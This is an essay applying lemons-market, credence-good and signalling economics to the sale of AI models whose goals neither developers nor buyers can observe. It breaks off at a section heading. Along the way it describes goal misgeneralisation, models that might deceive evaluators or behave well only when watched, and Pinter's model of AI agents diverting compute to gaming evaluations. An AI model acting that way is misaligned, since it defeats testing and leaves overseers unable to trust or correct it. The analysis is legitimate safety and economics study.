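# Symmetric ignorance: selling AI models whose goals neither developer nor buyer can observe

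## What does a seller know in a market for lemons, and what might an AI developer not know?

In a market for lemons (American slang for defective cars), sellers know the quality of their goods and buyers do not. The economist George Akerlof showed in 1970 that this gap in knowledge alone can prevent sales that would benefit both sides. Economists have since used the idea to study insurance, lending and hiring, and some researchers now apply it to artificial intelligence.

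Companies that develop advanced AI models sell access to them. A model's quality depends partly on the goals it pursues. Customers cannot observe these goals, and it is far from clear that developers can. If developers cannot, they lack the knowledge of their product's quality that Akerlof assumed used-car sellers have, and his conclusions may not apply.

### Akerlof's used cars

Suppose 100 people each own a used car, and 50 of the cars are good and 50 are lemons. A good car is worth $8,000 to its owner and $10,000 to a buyer. A lemon is worth $3,000 to its owner and $4,000 to a buyer. Every car is worth more to a buyer than to its owner, so all 100 should change hands, for a total gain of $150,000.

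Buyers, however, cannot tell the cars apart. A car picked at random is worth $7,000 to them on average, so they offer no more than that. The owner of a good car knows that it is good, would rather keep it than take $7,000, and withdraws it. Buyers realize this and expect every car still on sale to be a lemon, so the price drops to somewhere between $3,000 and $4,000. The lemons sell, the good cars stay with their owners, and $100,000 of the possible gain is lost. Economists call the withdrawal of the good cars adverse selection.

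According to *Markets with Asymmetric Information* (2001), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' paper explaining that year's prize, sellers of good units leave when they value a good unit more highly than buyers value an average one. If λ is the share of lemons, the average car in this example is worth $10,000 − $6,000λ to a buyer, which is less than the $8,000 a good car is worth to its owner once λ exceeds one third. With fewer lemons, all the cars can sell, although owners of good cars get less than their cars are worth to buyers.

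When quality varies across many grades, the market can collapse completely. In *The Market for "Lemons"*, Akerlof (1970) supposes that car quality x is spread evenly from 0 to 2, and that a car is worth x to its owner and 1.5x to a buyer. At a price p, only owners of cars with x below p will sell, so the average quality on offer is p/2, which is worth 0.75p to a buyer. At a price of 1, buyers will pay only 0.75. At 0.75, owners of the best remaining cars withdraw them, and buyers will pay only about 0.56. The same shortfall occurs at every price above zero, so no car sells, even though every car is worth 50% more to a buyer than to its owner.

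This argument depends on the seller's knowledge. Akerlof writes that "only the seller knows" the difference between a good car and a bad one, and the Academy's version also assumes that each seller knows the quality of his own units. The owner in the example refuses $7,000 because she knows which kind of car she has. If owners could not tell, they would have no reason to withdraw good cars sooner than lemons, and the unravelling would never start.

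Akerlof also explains how the seller comes to know more than the buyer. Someone who buys a new car knows only the odds that it is a lemon. After driving it for a while, she can estimate its quality better than a stranger can. An AI developer also has plenty of experience with its model, having built it and run it before anyone else could. But running a model may not reveal its goals the way driving a car reveals its faults.

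Work that applies the lemons idea to AI has mostly concerned qualities other than a model's goals. In *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market*, Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment in which participants worked through three tasks over ten rounds and could hand each decision to an AI system chosen from a pool of ten, some of them lemons. They defined quality by an accuracy score and a data-quality score, which represented how well the system generalised. Showing people the accuracy score alone improved their choices enough to offset a doubling of the share of lemons. This suggests that labels can help, but someone has to be able to measure what they report. Erlei and colleagues expressly leave alignment with human values out of their measure, so the experiment gives no reason to expect the same benefit for a quality that nobody has measured.

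### Why training does not settle a model's goals

A model's goals are the stable dispositions that determine what it tries to bring about, including in situations nobody has tested. A model can have goals in this sense whether or not it has experiences or wants anything as a person does. For example, a chess program has the goal of checkmate. A model is misaligned when its goals conflict with what its developer or user intends. A lemon in this market is a model with harmful goals.

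A company can build an AI model without knowing its goals. The developer chooses the training data, the rule that scores the model's outputs and the tests that precede release. During training, the model repeatedly produces outputs, the rule scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it turns inputs into outputs) to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Nobody writes a goal into the weights at any step, and because the score depends on what the model did, any dispositions that lead to the same behaviour earn the same score.

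The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained an agent in a video game to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. "Get the coin" and "go to that spot" had required identical movements throughout training, so the researchers could not have told from a perfect training score which goal the agent had learned. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) calls this goal-environment ambiguity, where two goals lead to the same behaviour in training but different behaviour outside it. The paper proves that training in an ambiguous environment may produce goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its abilities in new conditions but uses them to pursue a different goal.

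*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) reports results similar to the coin example in three simple games, two about finding cheese and one about keys and chests. On levels where the intended goal and a substitute required the same behaviour, agents from nearly every training set-up scored highly. On levels where the two required different behaviour, some agents did badly on the intended goal and well on the substitute, even though the substitute had never counted towards their score. The researchers could see this because they had thought of the substitute beforehand and built levels to expose it. The developer of a general-purpose model has no complete list of substitutes to test for.

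Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, generalises the point in what it calls the behavioral selection model, which holds that training favours whatever patterns of cognition lead to behaviour that gets those patterns selected. An AI model that earns reward when its code passes a set of tests might aim at working code, at reward itself, or at an unrelated long-term goal that it can serve only if it does well enough to be deployed. With any of these aims, it would write code that passes. A follow-up post, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, stresses that AI models that behave almost identically in training can produce radically different outcomes in deployment. It also concedes that the behavioral selection model leaves out how a system's own reflection affects its motivations. If that effect is large, even a correct account of what training selected would not fully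 determine the system's goals.

Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, approach the matter from statistical learning theory. They split the gap between a trained model and one that perfectly satisfies its objective into three parts:

gap = optimisation error + estimation error + approximation error

Optimisation error arises because the algorithm stops short of the best available solution, estimation error because the data are finite, and approximation error because the network can represent only some functions. None of these can be negative, so the model satisfies its objective only if all of them are zero, and in practice none is. That alone shows little about a model's goals, since a photo classifier that mislabels one beetle in a thousand also fails to satisfy its objective. The finite data matter more for the market, because far more functions fit the training sample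 than fit the world, and nobody can tell from the sample which one is right.

Even if training worked perfectly, the scoring rule would still be only a stand-in for what the developer wants. The *International AI Safety Report* describes an experiment in which feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that the answers were correct, without making the answers more accurate.

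### What a developer does know

Developers can still know a lot about other aspects of their models. Capabilities are easier to measure than goals, because a developer can set a thousand programming problems and count the correct solutions. A model might hide an ability by underperforming, but it cannot display one it lacks unless the answers have leaked. A developer can also measure reliability on ordinary tasks by counting failures, and if its logs cover many customers, it will often know more about failure rates than any one of them. It knows most about its own effort, including how long it spent on safety testing, which warnings it followed up and which checks it dropped to meet a deadline. On all these points, the developer is much like Akerlof's seller, who knows more than the buyer about what is being sold.

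A model's goals are harder to test than a car's safety because a good result has more than one explanation. *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure*, an essay by Holden Karnofsky on Cold Takes, notes that a crash test gives a fair idea of what would happen in a real crash. If a change in training leads to fewer observed deceptions, however, the model may have become more honest, better at deceiving, or better at judging when it would be caught. Karnofsky's example of a product that behaved differently under test is Volkswagen, whose engines ran their emissions controls only in the laboratory and emitted up to 40 times more nitrogen oxides on the road. Volkswagen had programmed the engines to do this, so it was an informed seller concealing a lemon. An AI model could come to behave well only when watched without any engineer having planned it, and its developer would then not be concealing anything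 it knew.

### Goods that buyers cannot judge after use

Economists also classify goods by when a buyer can judge them. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) gives clothes as an example of a search good, which a shopper can inspect before paying, and wine as an example of an experience good, because the buyer learns its quality by drinking it. The buyer of a credence good cannot judge its quality even after using it. Michael Darby and Edi Karni added this category in 1973, with repairs as their typical case, since an owner whose car runs again still does not know whether it needed the new part.

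Most of a model's capabilities are experience goods, or search goods where the developer offers a trial. Its goals are a credence good, because a customer could get a year of excellent service from a well-aligned model or from a misaligned one that had no occasion to act differently. No amount of good service proves that a model's goals are good, although a serious incident can expose harmful ones.

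In the usual theory of credence goods, the seller knows more than the buyer about what the buyer needs. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) defines credence goods by this difference in knowledge about quality, and most of the frauds it analyses exploit it. The paper cites a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely to undergo one of seven major operations than doctors and their families were. Doctors' families may differ from other patients in other ways, but we would expect such a gap if surgeons sold fewer needless operations to people able to question them.

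There may be no expert on a model's goals, even among its developers. Lupton (2005), in *Shared quality uncertainty and the introduction of indeterminate goods*, proposed a separate category for goods whose quality is uncertain to everyone in the market. The uncertainty may come from a product's newness, its past (as in the art market) or its future effects (as with product safety). Uncertainty about a model's goals fits the last of these best, though much of it also comes from newness. Lupton holds that shared uncertainty can also disrupt a market, so trade may not go smoothly even when the seller knows as little as the buyer.

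### Who knows more, the seller or the buyer?

Markets with the same goods and the same prices can work out differently depending on who knows what. Four cases bear on AI models.

- An informed seller faces an uninformed buyer. This is Akerlof's market, in which good units leave first.
- A partly informed seller can tell some grades apart but not all. A developer might recognise a crudely misaligned model and yet be unable to tell a subtly misaligned one from a good one. More knowledge on the seller's side does not always mean less trade: Levin (2001), in *Information and the Market for Lemons*, found that it makes buyers warier and so lowers demand, but may also shift supply, and the balance can go either way.
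- Neither side can observe quality, and both hold the same beliefs about it. This is symmetric ignorance. Kartik and Zhong (2026), in *Lemonade from lemons*, work out how a sale between one seller and one buyer goes under every possible division of knowledge, and in their basic model the two parties do exactly as well when neither knows anything as when both know everything. That model assumes that the good is never worth less to the buyer than it costs the seller to provide, which is a generous assumption about a model that might do harm.
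- The buyer knows more than the seller. *Asymmetric solutions to asymmetric information problems* (2021) calls this a market for gems, with footballers, artworks and diamonds among its examples. An informed buyer accepts an average price only for items worth more than that, so sellers raise their prices and the low-value items go unsold. A large customer that ran a model inside its own systems, and kept the records to itself, could end up in this position.

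Symmetric ignorance is a hypothesis about AI developers, and a developer's word can't establish it, since a seller with bad news has every reason to claim ignorance. The argument from training doesn't establish it either, because that argument concerns what one can infer from behaviour, and a developer also has the weights, training data and logs. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives some reason to doubt the hypothesis. Its researchers trained simple agents to pursue one goal object, or two different ones in successive stages, then recorded the agents' preferences in unfamiliar environments. A model with only a few hidden variables, whose values change in a regular way during training, fitted those preferences well. A training history, which the developer has and the customer usually lacks, may therefore contain information about goals. However,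 these were small agents with goals the researchers had picked in advance, and a commercial language model is a much harder case.

A seller counts as informed only if it knows more than the buyer. Akerlof notes that his analysis of equal information still holds when traders know only probabilities, even if these vary from car to car, as long as both sides hold the same ones. A developer and a customer who both put the chance of harmful goals at 5 per cent are symmetrically ignorant, however much or little they know about the model. If the developer has seen something in its logs that raises its own estimate to 20 per cent, it is an informed seller, even though it still does not know the model's goals.

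## Does the market still fail when sellers know no more than buyers?

Suppose the owners of the 100 used cars, half of which are lemons, cannot tell which kind they have. Each owner now values her car at $5,500, the average of $8,000 and $3,000, while a buyer values it at $7,000. At any price in between, every owner wants to sell and every buyer wants to buy, so all 100 cars are sold and the two sides share the full gain of $150,000. When owners knew which kind they had, only the lemons sold and the gain was $50,000.

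Good cars stay on the market because no owner knows that she has one, and buyers learn nothing bad from an owner's willingness to sell. Half of the buyers still overpay for a lemon, but the other half get a bargain, and buyers gain on average at any price below $7,000. The result also reverses in Akerlof's example with a continuous range of quality, where no car sold at any price because owners knew their cars' quality. An owner who does not know her car's quality values it at 1, a buyer values it at 1.5, and every car sells.

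If a developer and its customers hold the same beliefs about a model's goals, the price of access will reflect those beliefs, and trade will go ahead. Well-aligned and misaligned models will sell at the same price, so a developer whose model happens to have good goals earns nothing extra for it.

### How trade changes as sellers learn more

A simple example shows that trade need not shrink steadily from this point to Akerlof's result as sellers learn more. A good comes in three equally likely grades, worth 0, 20 and 40 to sellers and 14, 28 and 42 to buyers. Every grade is worth more to a buyer than to a seller, so everything should trade, and selling one unit of each grade would bring a total gain of 14 + 8 + 2 = 24.

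Sellers who don't know a unit's grade value it at 20, the average of their values for the three grades, and buyers value it at 28. Every unit therefore sells at a price between 20 and 28.

Now suppose sellers can recognise the worst grade but cannot tell the middle grade from the best. A seller whose unit is not the worst grade values it at 30, the average of 20 and 40, and will not take less. At a price of 30, all the sellers would sell, but the average unit would be worth only 28 to a buyer, so only the worst grade sells, at a price between 0 and 14.

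If sellers can recognise every grade, the owner of a middle-grade unit will sell for 20 or more. Buyers who expect to get one of the two lower grades value a unit at 21 on average, so both of those grades sell at a price between 20 and 21. The best grade stays unsold because its owner wants 40, and buyers would pay no more than 28 even if all three grades were on offer.

| What sellers can recognise | What sells | Price | Gain from one unit of each grade |
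|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | All three grades | 20 to 28 | 24 |
| Only the worst grade | The worst grade | 0 to 14 | 14 |
| Every grade | The worst and middle grades | 20 to 21 | 22 |

Trade therefore falls and then recovers as sellers learn more. Partial knowledge is the most harmful in this example, because the owner of a middle unit thinks it might be the best and holds out for 30.

Levin identified two effects that explain this pattern. The first is a "buyer's curse", which lowers demand as sellers learn more. A buyer gets a unit only when its owner would rather have the money, and that is a worse sign when the owner knows more. The second effect is on supply, because bad news about a unit lowers the price its owner will accept and good news raises it. When sellers learn to recognise the worst grade, owners of the other two grades raise their minimum price from 20 to 30, which is more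 than buyers will pay. When sellers learn to recognise every grade, owners of middle units lower their minimum back to 20, which buyers will pay. Whether trade rises or falls depends on which effect is larger.

It also matters which grade sellers can recognise. If they could recognise only the best grade, the remaining owners would value their units at 10 and buyers would value them at 21, so the worst and middle grades would both sell and the gain would be 22. A developer whose tests catch only crude misalignment is closer to the less favourable case, where sellers can recognise only the worst grade. Whether real developers are in that position is an empirical question.

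The analogy is limited because the sellers in this example value a good unit more than a bad one and lose it when they sell. An AI developer can sell access to a model and keep using it, and the model costs about the same to run whatever its goals are. A developer that knows it has a good model therefore has much less reason to withhold it than the owner of a good car. Adverse selection is more likely to occur earlier, when the developer decides how much to spend on alignment. If extra alignment work costs money and customers pay the same price without it, developers may not do the work, and the market then lacks good models because nobody builds them.

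### What happens when buyers learn what sellers know

Levin finds that giving buyers the sellers' private information always improves trade if market demand slopes downward, meaning that buyers want less as the price rises. In a lemons market demand can slope upward, because a higher price attracts better units. In the three-grade example, suppose sellers and buyers can both recognise the worst grade. The worst units then sell at a price between 0 and 14. The others also sell, because they are worth 30 to their owners and 35 to buyers, and trade again produces the full gain of 24.

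However, public information can do harm when it reveals less than sellers know. Roberts (2015), in *The Effects of Buyer Information on Consumer and Total Welfare*, studies signals that let all buyers sort goods into groups, such as brands, without revealing the quality of any single item. Such a signal can reduce trade. Suppose that 30 of the 100 used cars are lemons and that owners know which. The average car is worth $8,200 to a buyer, so all 100 sell at a price just above $8,000. Buyers then learn that the cars come from two brands of 50 cars each, one with 5 lemons and the other with 25. All the cars of the first brand still sell. The average car of the second brand is worth only $7,000 to a buyer, so the owners of its 25 good cars withdraw them, and the total gain from trade falls by $50,000.

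If the owners know no more than the buyers, the same news lowers the price but does not stop the sale. An owner of the second brand lowers her estimate to $5,500 when the buyers lower theirs to $7,000, so she still sells. Similarly, a crude public test of an AI model's goals would not by itself stop trade if developers and buyers were equally ignorant, but it could if developers already knew more than the test revealed.

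### When only some sellers are ignorant

Several developers compete in the market for AI models, and some may know more about their models than others. In *Revisiting the Lemons Market*, Kessler (2001) analyses a used-car market in which some sellers do not know the quality of their own cars. She finds that adding ignorant sellers may improve or worsen the market, depending on the size of the potential gains from trade and how good the sellers' information is on average. In an earlier version of the paper, Kessler (1996) states that market performance is in general nonmonotonic in the number of uninformed sellers, meaning that it neither always improves nor always worsens as that number grows.

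This can happen with the original 100 cars, half of them lemons. If every owner knows what they have, the 50 lemons sell and the gain is $50,000. Now suppose that 20 owners, half of them with lemons, don't know what they have and want at least $5,500. If they sold at that price alongside the 40 informed owners of lemons, only 10 of the 60 cars on offer would be good, and the average car would be worth $5,000 to a buyer. Buyers refuse to pay $5,500, so the ignorant owners keep their cars and only 40 lemons sell. The gain falls to $40,000 because 10 lemons that would have sold now stay with owners who think their cars might be good.

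The market improves when 40 owners are ignorant. At $5,500, informed owners now offer their 30 lemons and ignorant owners offer all 40 of their cars, 20 of which are good. The average car is worth about $5,714 to a buyer, so all 70 sell and the gain is $90,000. The turning point in this example comes when a third of the owners are ignorant. It would come sooner if buyers valued the cars more highly, which is why the potential gains from trade matter in Kessler's result.

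### When nobody knows who is informed

In the examples so far, everyone knows who is informed. But a customer of an AI company does not know what the developer has seen in its logs, and the developer may not know what a large customer has learned from running the model. Janssen and Roy (2023), in *Information Uncertainty*, study a market of this kind, in which two buyers bid at the same time for a seller's single item. Each of the three knows either the item's exact quality or only the odds of each possible quality, and nobody knows which of the others are informed.

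The item would always sell if it were common knowledge that all three were informed, or that all three were ignorant. Without that common knowledge, the sale can fail in either case.

The following example satisfies their conditions. A high-quality item is worth 90 to the seller and 100 to a buyer, a low-quality item is worth 0 to the seller and 50 to a buyer, and the two are equally likely. The seller has a 50% chance of knowing the quality. In one equilibrium, both buyers bid 50 whatever they know. A seller who doesn't know the quality accepts, because the item is worth 45 to him on average. But he would refuse a bid of 60, because he believes that only a buyer who knew the quality was high would bid that much, and a high-quality item is worth 90 to him.

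A buyer who knows that the quality is high could bid 90 and win for certain, with a profit of 10. If she hides her knowledge and bids 50, she wins only if the seller is ignorant and picks her bid over the other buyer's. This gives her a one-quarter chance of a profit of 50, or 12.5 on average, so she hides what she knows. If the seller also knows that the quality is high, he refuses her bid, and the item goes unsold even though all three may know it is good.

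Janssen and Roy also describe an equilibrium in which the sale fails even though everyone is ignorant. Ignorant buyers bid only what a low-quality item is worth to the seller, and an ignorant seller turns that down because the item may be better. An ignorant buyer has reason to be cautious about bidding more, because winning suggests that the quality is low, since a rival who knew it was high might have outbid her. For some parameter values, trade fails in every equilibrium.

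AI developers mostly post prices rather than take bids, so this mechanism fits negotiated contracts with large customers better than ordinary subscriptions. Still, it qualifies the result that symmetric ignorance is good for trade, because ignorance on both sides may not be enough if each side suspects that the other is informed.

### When the buyer knows more

Ignorant sellers do badly when buyers are well informed. In the three-grade example, suppose that buyers can recognise every grade and sellers can recognise none. At a price of 14, buyers take all three grades, which cost sellers an average of 20 to give up. At 28, buyers take only the middle and best grades, which cost an average of 30. Sellers lose money at both prices. They can sell without a loss only at a price between 40 and 42, where buyers take only the best grade. The gain is then 2 out of a possible 24, lower than under any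 division of knowledge in the table.

*Asymmetric solutions to asymmetric information problems* describes this market for gems. Such a market can also disappear completely. If the best grade were worth exactly 42 to both sides, sellers would have nothing to gain at any price. Kartik and Zhong treat complete breakdown with an ignorant seller and a fully informed buyer as a special case of their model. They also show that when the seller is ignorant, a buyer who isn't fully informed can often do better than one who is, because the seller has less to fear from her decision to buy.

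Here too, how badly the market fails depends on how the seller's costs vary with quality. Kartik and Zhong distinguish adverse selection, where the items that buyers value most are also the most costly for the seller to part with, from favourable selection, where they are the least costly. If all items cost the seller the same, the seller faces only the ordinary problem of setting a price without knowing what the customer would pay. A developer that charges for access to a model is close to this case. When a customer discovers that the model has harmful goals and stops buying, the remaining customers are no more expensive to serve. If the developer were liable for damage, selection would be favourable, because the customers who stayed away would be the ones likely to suffer it.

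### Harm to people outside the sale

In all these examples, only the gains to buyers and sellers count, and more trade is better. More trade may not be better when the product can injure other people. An AI model with harmful goals could cause a great deal of external harm, which is harm to people who are neither buyers nor sellers.

Suppose that a model is worth 100 to its buyer if it is aligned and −50 if it is misaligned, that both sides put the chance of misalignment at 10%, and that they are right. These numbers are purely illustrative. The buyer will pay up to

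0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 50 = 85.

A misaligned model also does 2,000 of harm to others, so the expected external harm is 0.1 × 2,000 = 200. If we ignore the cost of running the model, a sale benefits the developer and the buyer by a combined 85 but does 200 of expected harm to everyone else. The sale still goes ahead because neither the developer nor the buyer bears that harm.

The market still fails, but by trading too much of a dangerous product rather than too little of a good one, as in Akerlof's market. Symmetric ignorance makes this failure more likely because it removes the suspicion that might otherwise have prevented the sale.

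If p is the chance of misalignment, the model is worth 100 − 150p to the buyer, which is positive until p reaches two thirds. If we also count the harm to others, the total is 100 − 2,150p, which is negative when p exceeds about 4.7%. The market therefore fails when p is between about 4.7% and 67%, because the buyer would pay something for a model that does more harm than good on average.

The result depends on the size of the external harm. With a 10% chance of misalignment, the sale is worth making overall if a misaligned model does less than 850 of harm to others. A model that could do little outside its buyer's own business might well meet that condition, but one able to attack other companies' computer systems might not. Used cars can injure strangers too, but the harm from bad brakes is usually small enough that Akerlof could leave it out without changing his conclusion.

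Whether the market works also depends on the shared beliefs being accurate. A developer and a buyer who both put the chance of misalignment at 1% when it is really 10% are still symmetrically ignorant. The buyer would pay up to 98.5 for something worth 85 to her on average, and both would put the expected harm to others at 20 when it is 200. A market can correct such a mistake if some traders know better and profit from it, but under symmetric ignorance nobody knows better. Shared pessimism can also prevent a sale worth making. If both sides put the chance at 70% when it is really 1%, the buyer would value the model at −5 and would not take it even for free.

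A buyer who dislikes risk will pay less than 85, and if she dislikes it enough, she will not buy. Risk aversion can prevent a sale even without external harm. In the three-grade example with ignorant sellers, the gap between 20 and 28 disappears if sellers do not mind the uncertainty but buyers demand a discount of more than 8 for bearing it.

AI models are riskier than used cars in one respect. A dealer who buys all 100 cars can expect to get close to the average share of good ones. A thousand companies that buy access to the same model will all have an aligned model or all have a misaligned one, so they would suffer losses at the same time, and an insurer couldn't easily spread the risk. Buyers' caution could therefore reduce sales quite a lot. But each buyer is cautious about her own loss of 50, and only by luck would that reduce sales to the level warranted by the 2,000 of external harm.

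### When owners know a model's goals but cannot enforce their own

*AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that the market would avoid this harm if buyers knew what goals their models had. In Pinter's model of a whole economy, firms know exactly what their AI agents are trying to achieve, but they cannot dictate how the agents use the computing capacity they control.

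Each agent divides its firm's capacity between useful work and an unauthorised task, such as passing an evaluation without doing what the evaluation was meant to check. If A is the firm's capacity and b is the amount diverted, the agent chooses b to maximise

m × profit(A − b) + f(b).

Here f(b) is the agent's score on the unauthorised task, which the owner does not value, and m is the share of profit that the firm expects to keep after allowing for a possible economy-wide disaster. Pinter calls this disaster a common loss, and its probability rises with the total capacity that all agents divert.

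Price changes partly limit how much capacity the agents divert. When agents divert capacity, firms have less useful AI for their workers to use, so they want fewer workers and wages fall. Lower wages and the scarcity of useful AI make each remaining unit of useful AI more profitable. Since the agent cares about profit as well as its score, it diverts less than it would have if wages had stayed the same. Pinter calls this price discipline. If the agent gives little enough weight to its score, it may divert nothing, so a misaligned agent does not always act on its goals.

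The common loss works against this. It reduces profits but does not affect the agent's score, so as a disaster becomes more likely, useful work becomes less attractive to the agent than before, relative to the unauthorised task. Agents then divert more capacity, which makes a disaster even more likely. With one set of numbers, under which a disaster would destroy 99% of output, Pinter finds three equilibria, in which agents divert about 3%, 35% or 87% of capacity. The agents' goals are identical in all three. Even an owner who knew those goals exactly could not predict from them alone how much capacity her agent would divert, because that also depends on what other agents do.

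Firms also tend to invest too much. A firm that installs more AI capacity considers its own exposure to the common loss but treats the probability of that loss as fixed, although investment by all firms together raises it. In Pinter's economy with a single industry, a small coordinated cut in capacity makes people better off under fairly general conditions. In one numerical example, firms install 1 unit of capacity when about 0.86 would be best. This is another case of external harm, and it arises even though no one is ignorant of the agents' goals. Knowledge would still help owners who could act on it, since Pinter shows that private and social investment choices coincide if owners can prevent diversion altogether.

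More AI is sometimes better in his model. When he adds a second industry, more capacity in one can raise the price of the other's product, which draws the other industry's agents back to useful work. In his main two-industry example, firms invest too little in one of the industries. More checking does not always help. If every firm pays for tests that make diversion less rewarding, useful production expands and wages rise, which partly offsets the benefit. But moving a little spending from capacity to such tests makes people better off, because agents divert less and useful output hardly changes.

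To gauge realistic magnitudes, Pinter collected three sets of plausible values from each of four language models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Each of the twelve sets of central estimates led to a single equilibrium, in which agents diverted between 1% and 6.6% of capacity and the chance of a common loss was between 0.1% and 1.3%. Feedback from the common loss added at most 0.13 percentage points to diversion. Some of the models' more pessimistic scenarios were far worse, and two of the 36 implied loss probabilities of about 68% and 83%. Pinter describes the exercise as exploratory, and it deserves little weight as evidence because the language models were guessing how AI agents behave, which nobody had measured.

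Price discipline also depends on the agent placing some value on its firm's profit. Under symmetric ignorance, nobody knows whether a model values that profit, and an agent indifferent to it would not respond to changes in wages or prices. Pinter suggests that competition between AI providers could add a further restraint, because firms could switch away from models more prone to diversion. But firms would first need a way to tell which models those are.

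## Can a developer signal or disclose what it does not know?

A seller who knows that her car is good can convince a buyer in two ways. She can signal, by taking a costly step that would not be worthwhile for the seller of a bad car, or she can disclose, by producing evidence that the buyer can check. Daughety and Reinganum, in *Communicating quality*, treat signalling and disclosure as two ways of doing the same thing, and in both cases they assume that the firm knows the quality of its product. A developer that doesn't know its model's goals cannot signal or disclose them, but it may know other things that buyers would like to learn.

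### Spence's condition for signalling

Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, gives an example in which one group of workers produces 1 and another produces 2, and employers cannot tell them apart when hiring. Reaching education level y costs the less productive workers y and the more productive workers y/2. Education does not raise productivity in this example.

Suppose an employer pays 2 to anyone who reaches education level y* and 1 to everyone else. A less productive worker gets 1 without education and 2 − y* with it, so she skips it if y* is above 1. A more productive worker gets 1 without education and 2 − y*/2 with it, so she gets educated if y* is below 2. If y* is between 1 and 2, only the more productive workers get educated, so the employer is right to pay them more.

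This works because education costs the more productive workers less. If it cost everyone the same, both groups would make the same choice and employers would learn nothing from it. Signalling can also be wasteful. If the groups are the same size and y* is 1.5, a more productive worker keeps 1.25 after paying for her education, but every worker would earn 1.5 if nobody signalled.

Spence's workers need not think of themselves as signalling, or even know how productive they are, as long as they know how hard they find studying before they choose whether to enrol. If they found out only after enrolling, both groups would enrol equally often, and employers could again infer nothing about productivity from a degree.

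Daughety and Reinganum study a firm that can signal its product's quality through its price. When better goods cost more to produce, a firm with a good product loses less when a high price drives customers away, so a high price can reveal high quality. An AI model's running costs do not depend on its goals, so even a developer that knew those goals could not signal them through its price in this way.

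### Why an ignorant developer's actions reveal nothing

Let G be the model's goals, I the developer's private information, and A any action the developer might take, such as publishing a pledge or delaying a release. The developer can base A only on I and on chance. If I is independent of G, then

P(A | G) = Σ P(A | I) × P(I | G) = Σ P(A | I) × P(I) = P(A),

where the sum runs over everything the developer might privately know. By Bayes' rule,

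P(G | A) = P(G) × P(A | G) / P(A) = P(G).

Developers of aligned and misaligned models take the action equally often, so a buyer who sees it should not change her estimate of whether a model is aligned.

For example, suppose 100 of 1,000 developers have misaligned models, and the 300 developers with the most cash each spend $10 million on a safety campaign. If a developer's cash is unrelated to its model's goals, about 30 of those 300 have misaligned models, the same 10% as among all developers. The campaigns therefore give buyers no evidence of alignment, and would give none even if each cost $1 billion.

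All these probabilities are conditional on what the buyer already knows. Publicly known details of how a developer trained its model may be strong evidence about the model's goals, but both sides have already taken them into account. Spence distinguishes signals from indices, which are visible attributes that an applicant cannot change, such as age. Public facts about a finished model resemble indices, because the buyer can learn from them without the developer signalling anything.

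The proof assumes that nothing the developer privately knows is correlated with the model's goals. Even if the developer cannot observe those goals directly, a single worrying entry in its logs would violate this assumption. The proof also doesn't guarantee that buyers will respond correctly. If they wrongly believe that developers know their models' goals, they may pay extra for a model whose developer spent heavily on a campaign, which would give ignorant developers a reason to spend.

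### What safety work and promises can convey

The proof also assumes that the action leaves the model's goals unchanged. Safety work may improve them, in which case it makes the product better rather than signalling its quality. Similarly, a cannery that sterilises its tins sells safer food even if it doesn't know whether any particular tin was contaminated.

In the earlier illustration, a model is worth 100 to its buyer if aligned and −50 if misaligned. Alignment work that cuts the chance of misalignment from 10% to 5% raises the most she will pay from 85 to 92.5, provided she can see that the developer did the work. It also cuts the expected harm to outsiders from 200 to 100, so the extra 7.5 she will pay reflects only a small part of the benefit.

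Buyers also need to believe that the work is effective. If nobody can tell which models are misaligned, nobody can check this by counting misaligned models before and after, so the developer and the buyer could both overestimate what the work achieved.

A developer can also signal what it does know, including its own estimate of the risk. Suppose that half of all developers have private evidence that puts the chance of misalignment at 4%, and the other half have evidence that puts it at 16%. A buyer who knew which kind of developer she faced would pay up to 94 or up to 76. A low-risk developer could promise to give a sum F to charity, for each customer, if the model turned out to have harmful goals. If harmful goals always came to light, this promise would cost a low-risk developer 0.04F on average and a high-risk one 0.16F. Only the low-risk developer would gain by making it as long as

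0.04F < 18 < 0.16F,

which holds when F is between 112.5 and 450.

This meets Spence's condition, but buyers learn only the developer's estimate of the risk. A model from a low-risk developer still has a 4% chance of being misaligned. The promised amount, F, must also be larger when harmful goals can stay hidden. If only one misaligned model in five is ever exposed, F must be between 562.5 and 2,250, and even the low end is at least six times what the customer pays.

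Developers know how careful they have been, and some can show it, for example by delaying a release for further checks. A developer that cares about safety gives up less by waiting than one that cares only about being first. Buyers can therefore learn about the developer from a delay, but they learn about the model's goals only if careful developers tend to build better-aligned models.

### How silence unravels

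Disclosure requires evidence, but it doesn't require an action that is harder for some sellers than for others. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines a seller of boxes that hold between 0 and 100 apples. The seller knows how many apples are in each box and may say as little as he likes, but he cannot lie, because the buyer can count the apples later. If he says a box holds at least six, the buyer concludes it holds exactly six, since with seven he would have said "at least seven". If he says nothing, she concludes it is empty. He therefore does best to state the exact number.

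The same reasoning applies when many sellers have goods whose quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1. If all of them stay silent, buyers pay the average, 0.5. Every seller with quality above 0.5 then gains by disclosing it, which lowers the average quality among silent sellers to 0.25. Sellers above 0.25 now disclose too, and this process, which economists call the unravelling of silence, continues until only the worst seller has nothing to gain from disclosing.

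Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proves a similar result for a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product and can withhold any of them but not misreport them. The buyer assumes that anything he withholds is unfavourable, so he discloses everything relevant to her decision.

If this applied to AI models, nobody would need to force developers to publish what they know about their models' goals, because buyers would assume the worst of any developer that stayed silent. But Grossman's buyers know that the seller has counted the apples. Milgrom acknowledges a similar assumption in his own model, where the buyer can verify the statement "I have reported everything I know". He suggests one could drop this assumption by making the amount of data the salesman holds random and unverifiable, but does not pursue the idea.

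### When the seller may have nothing to disclose

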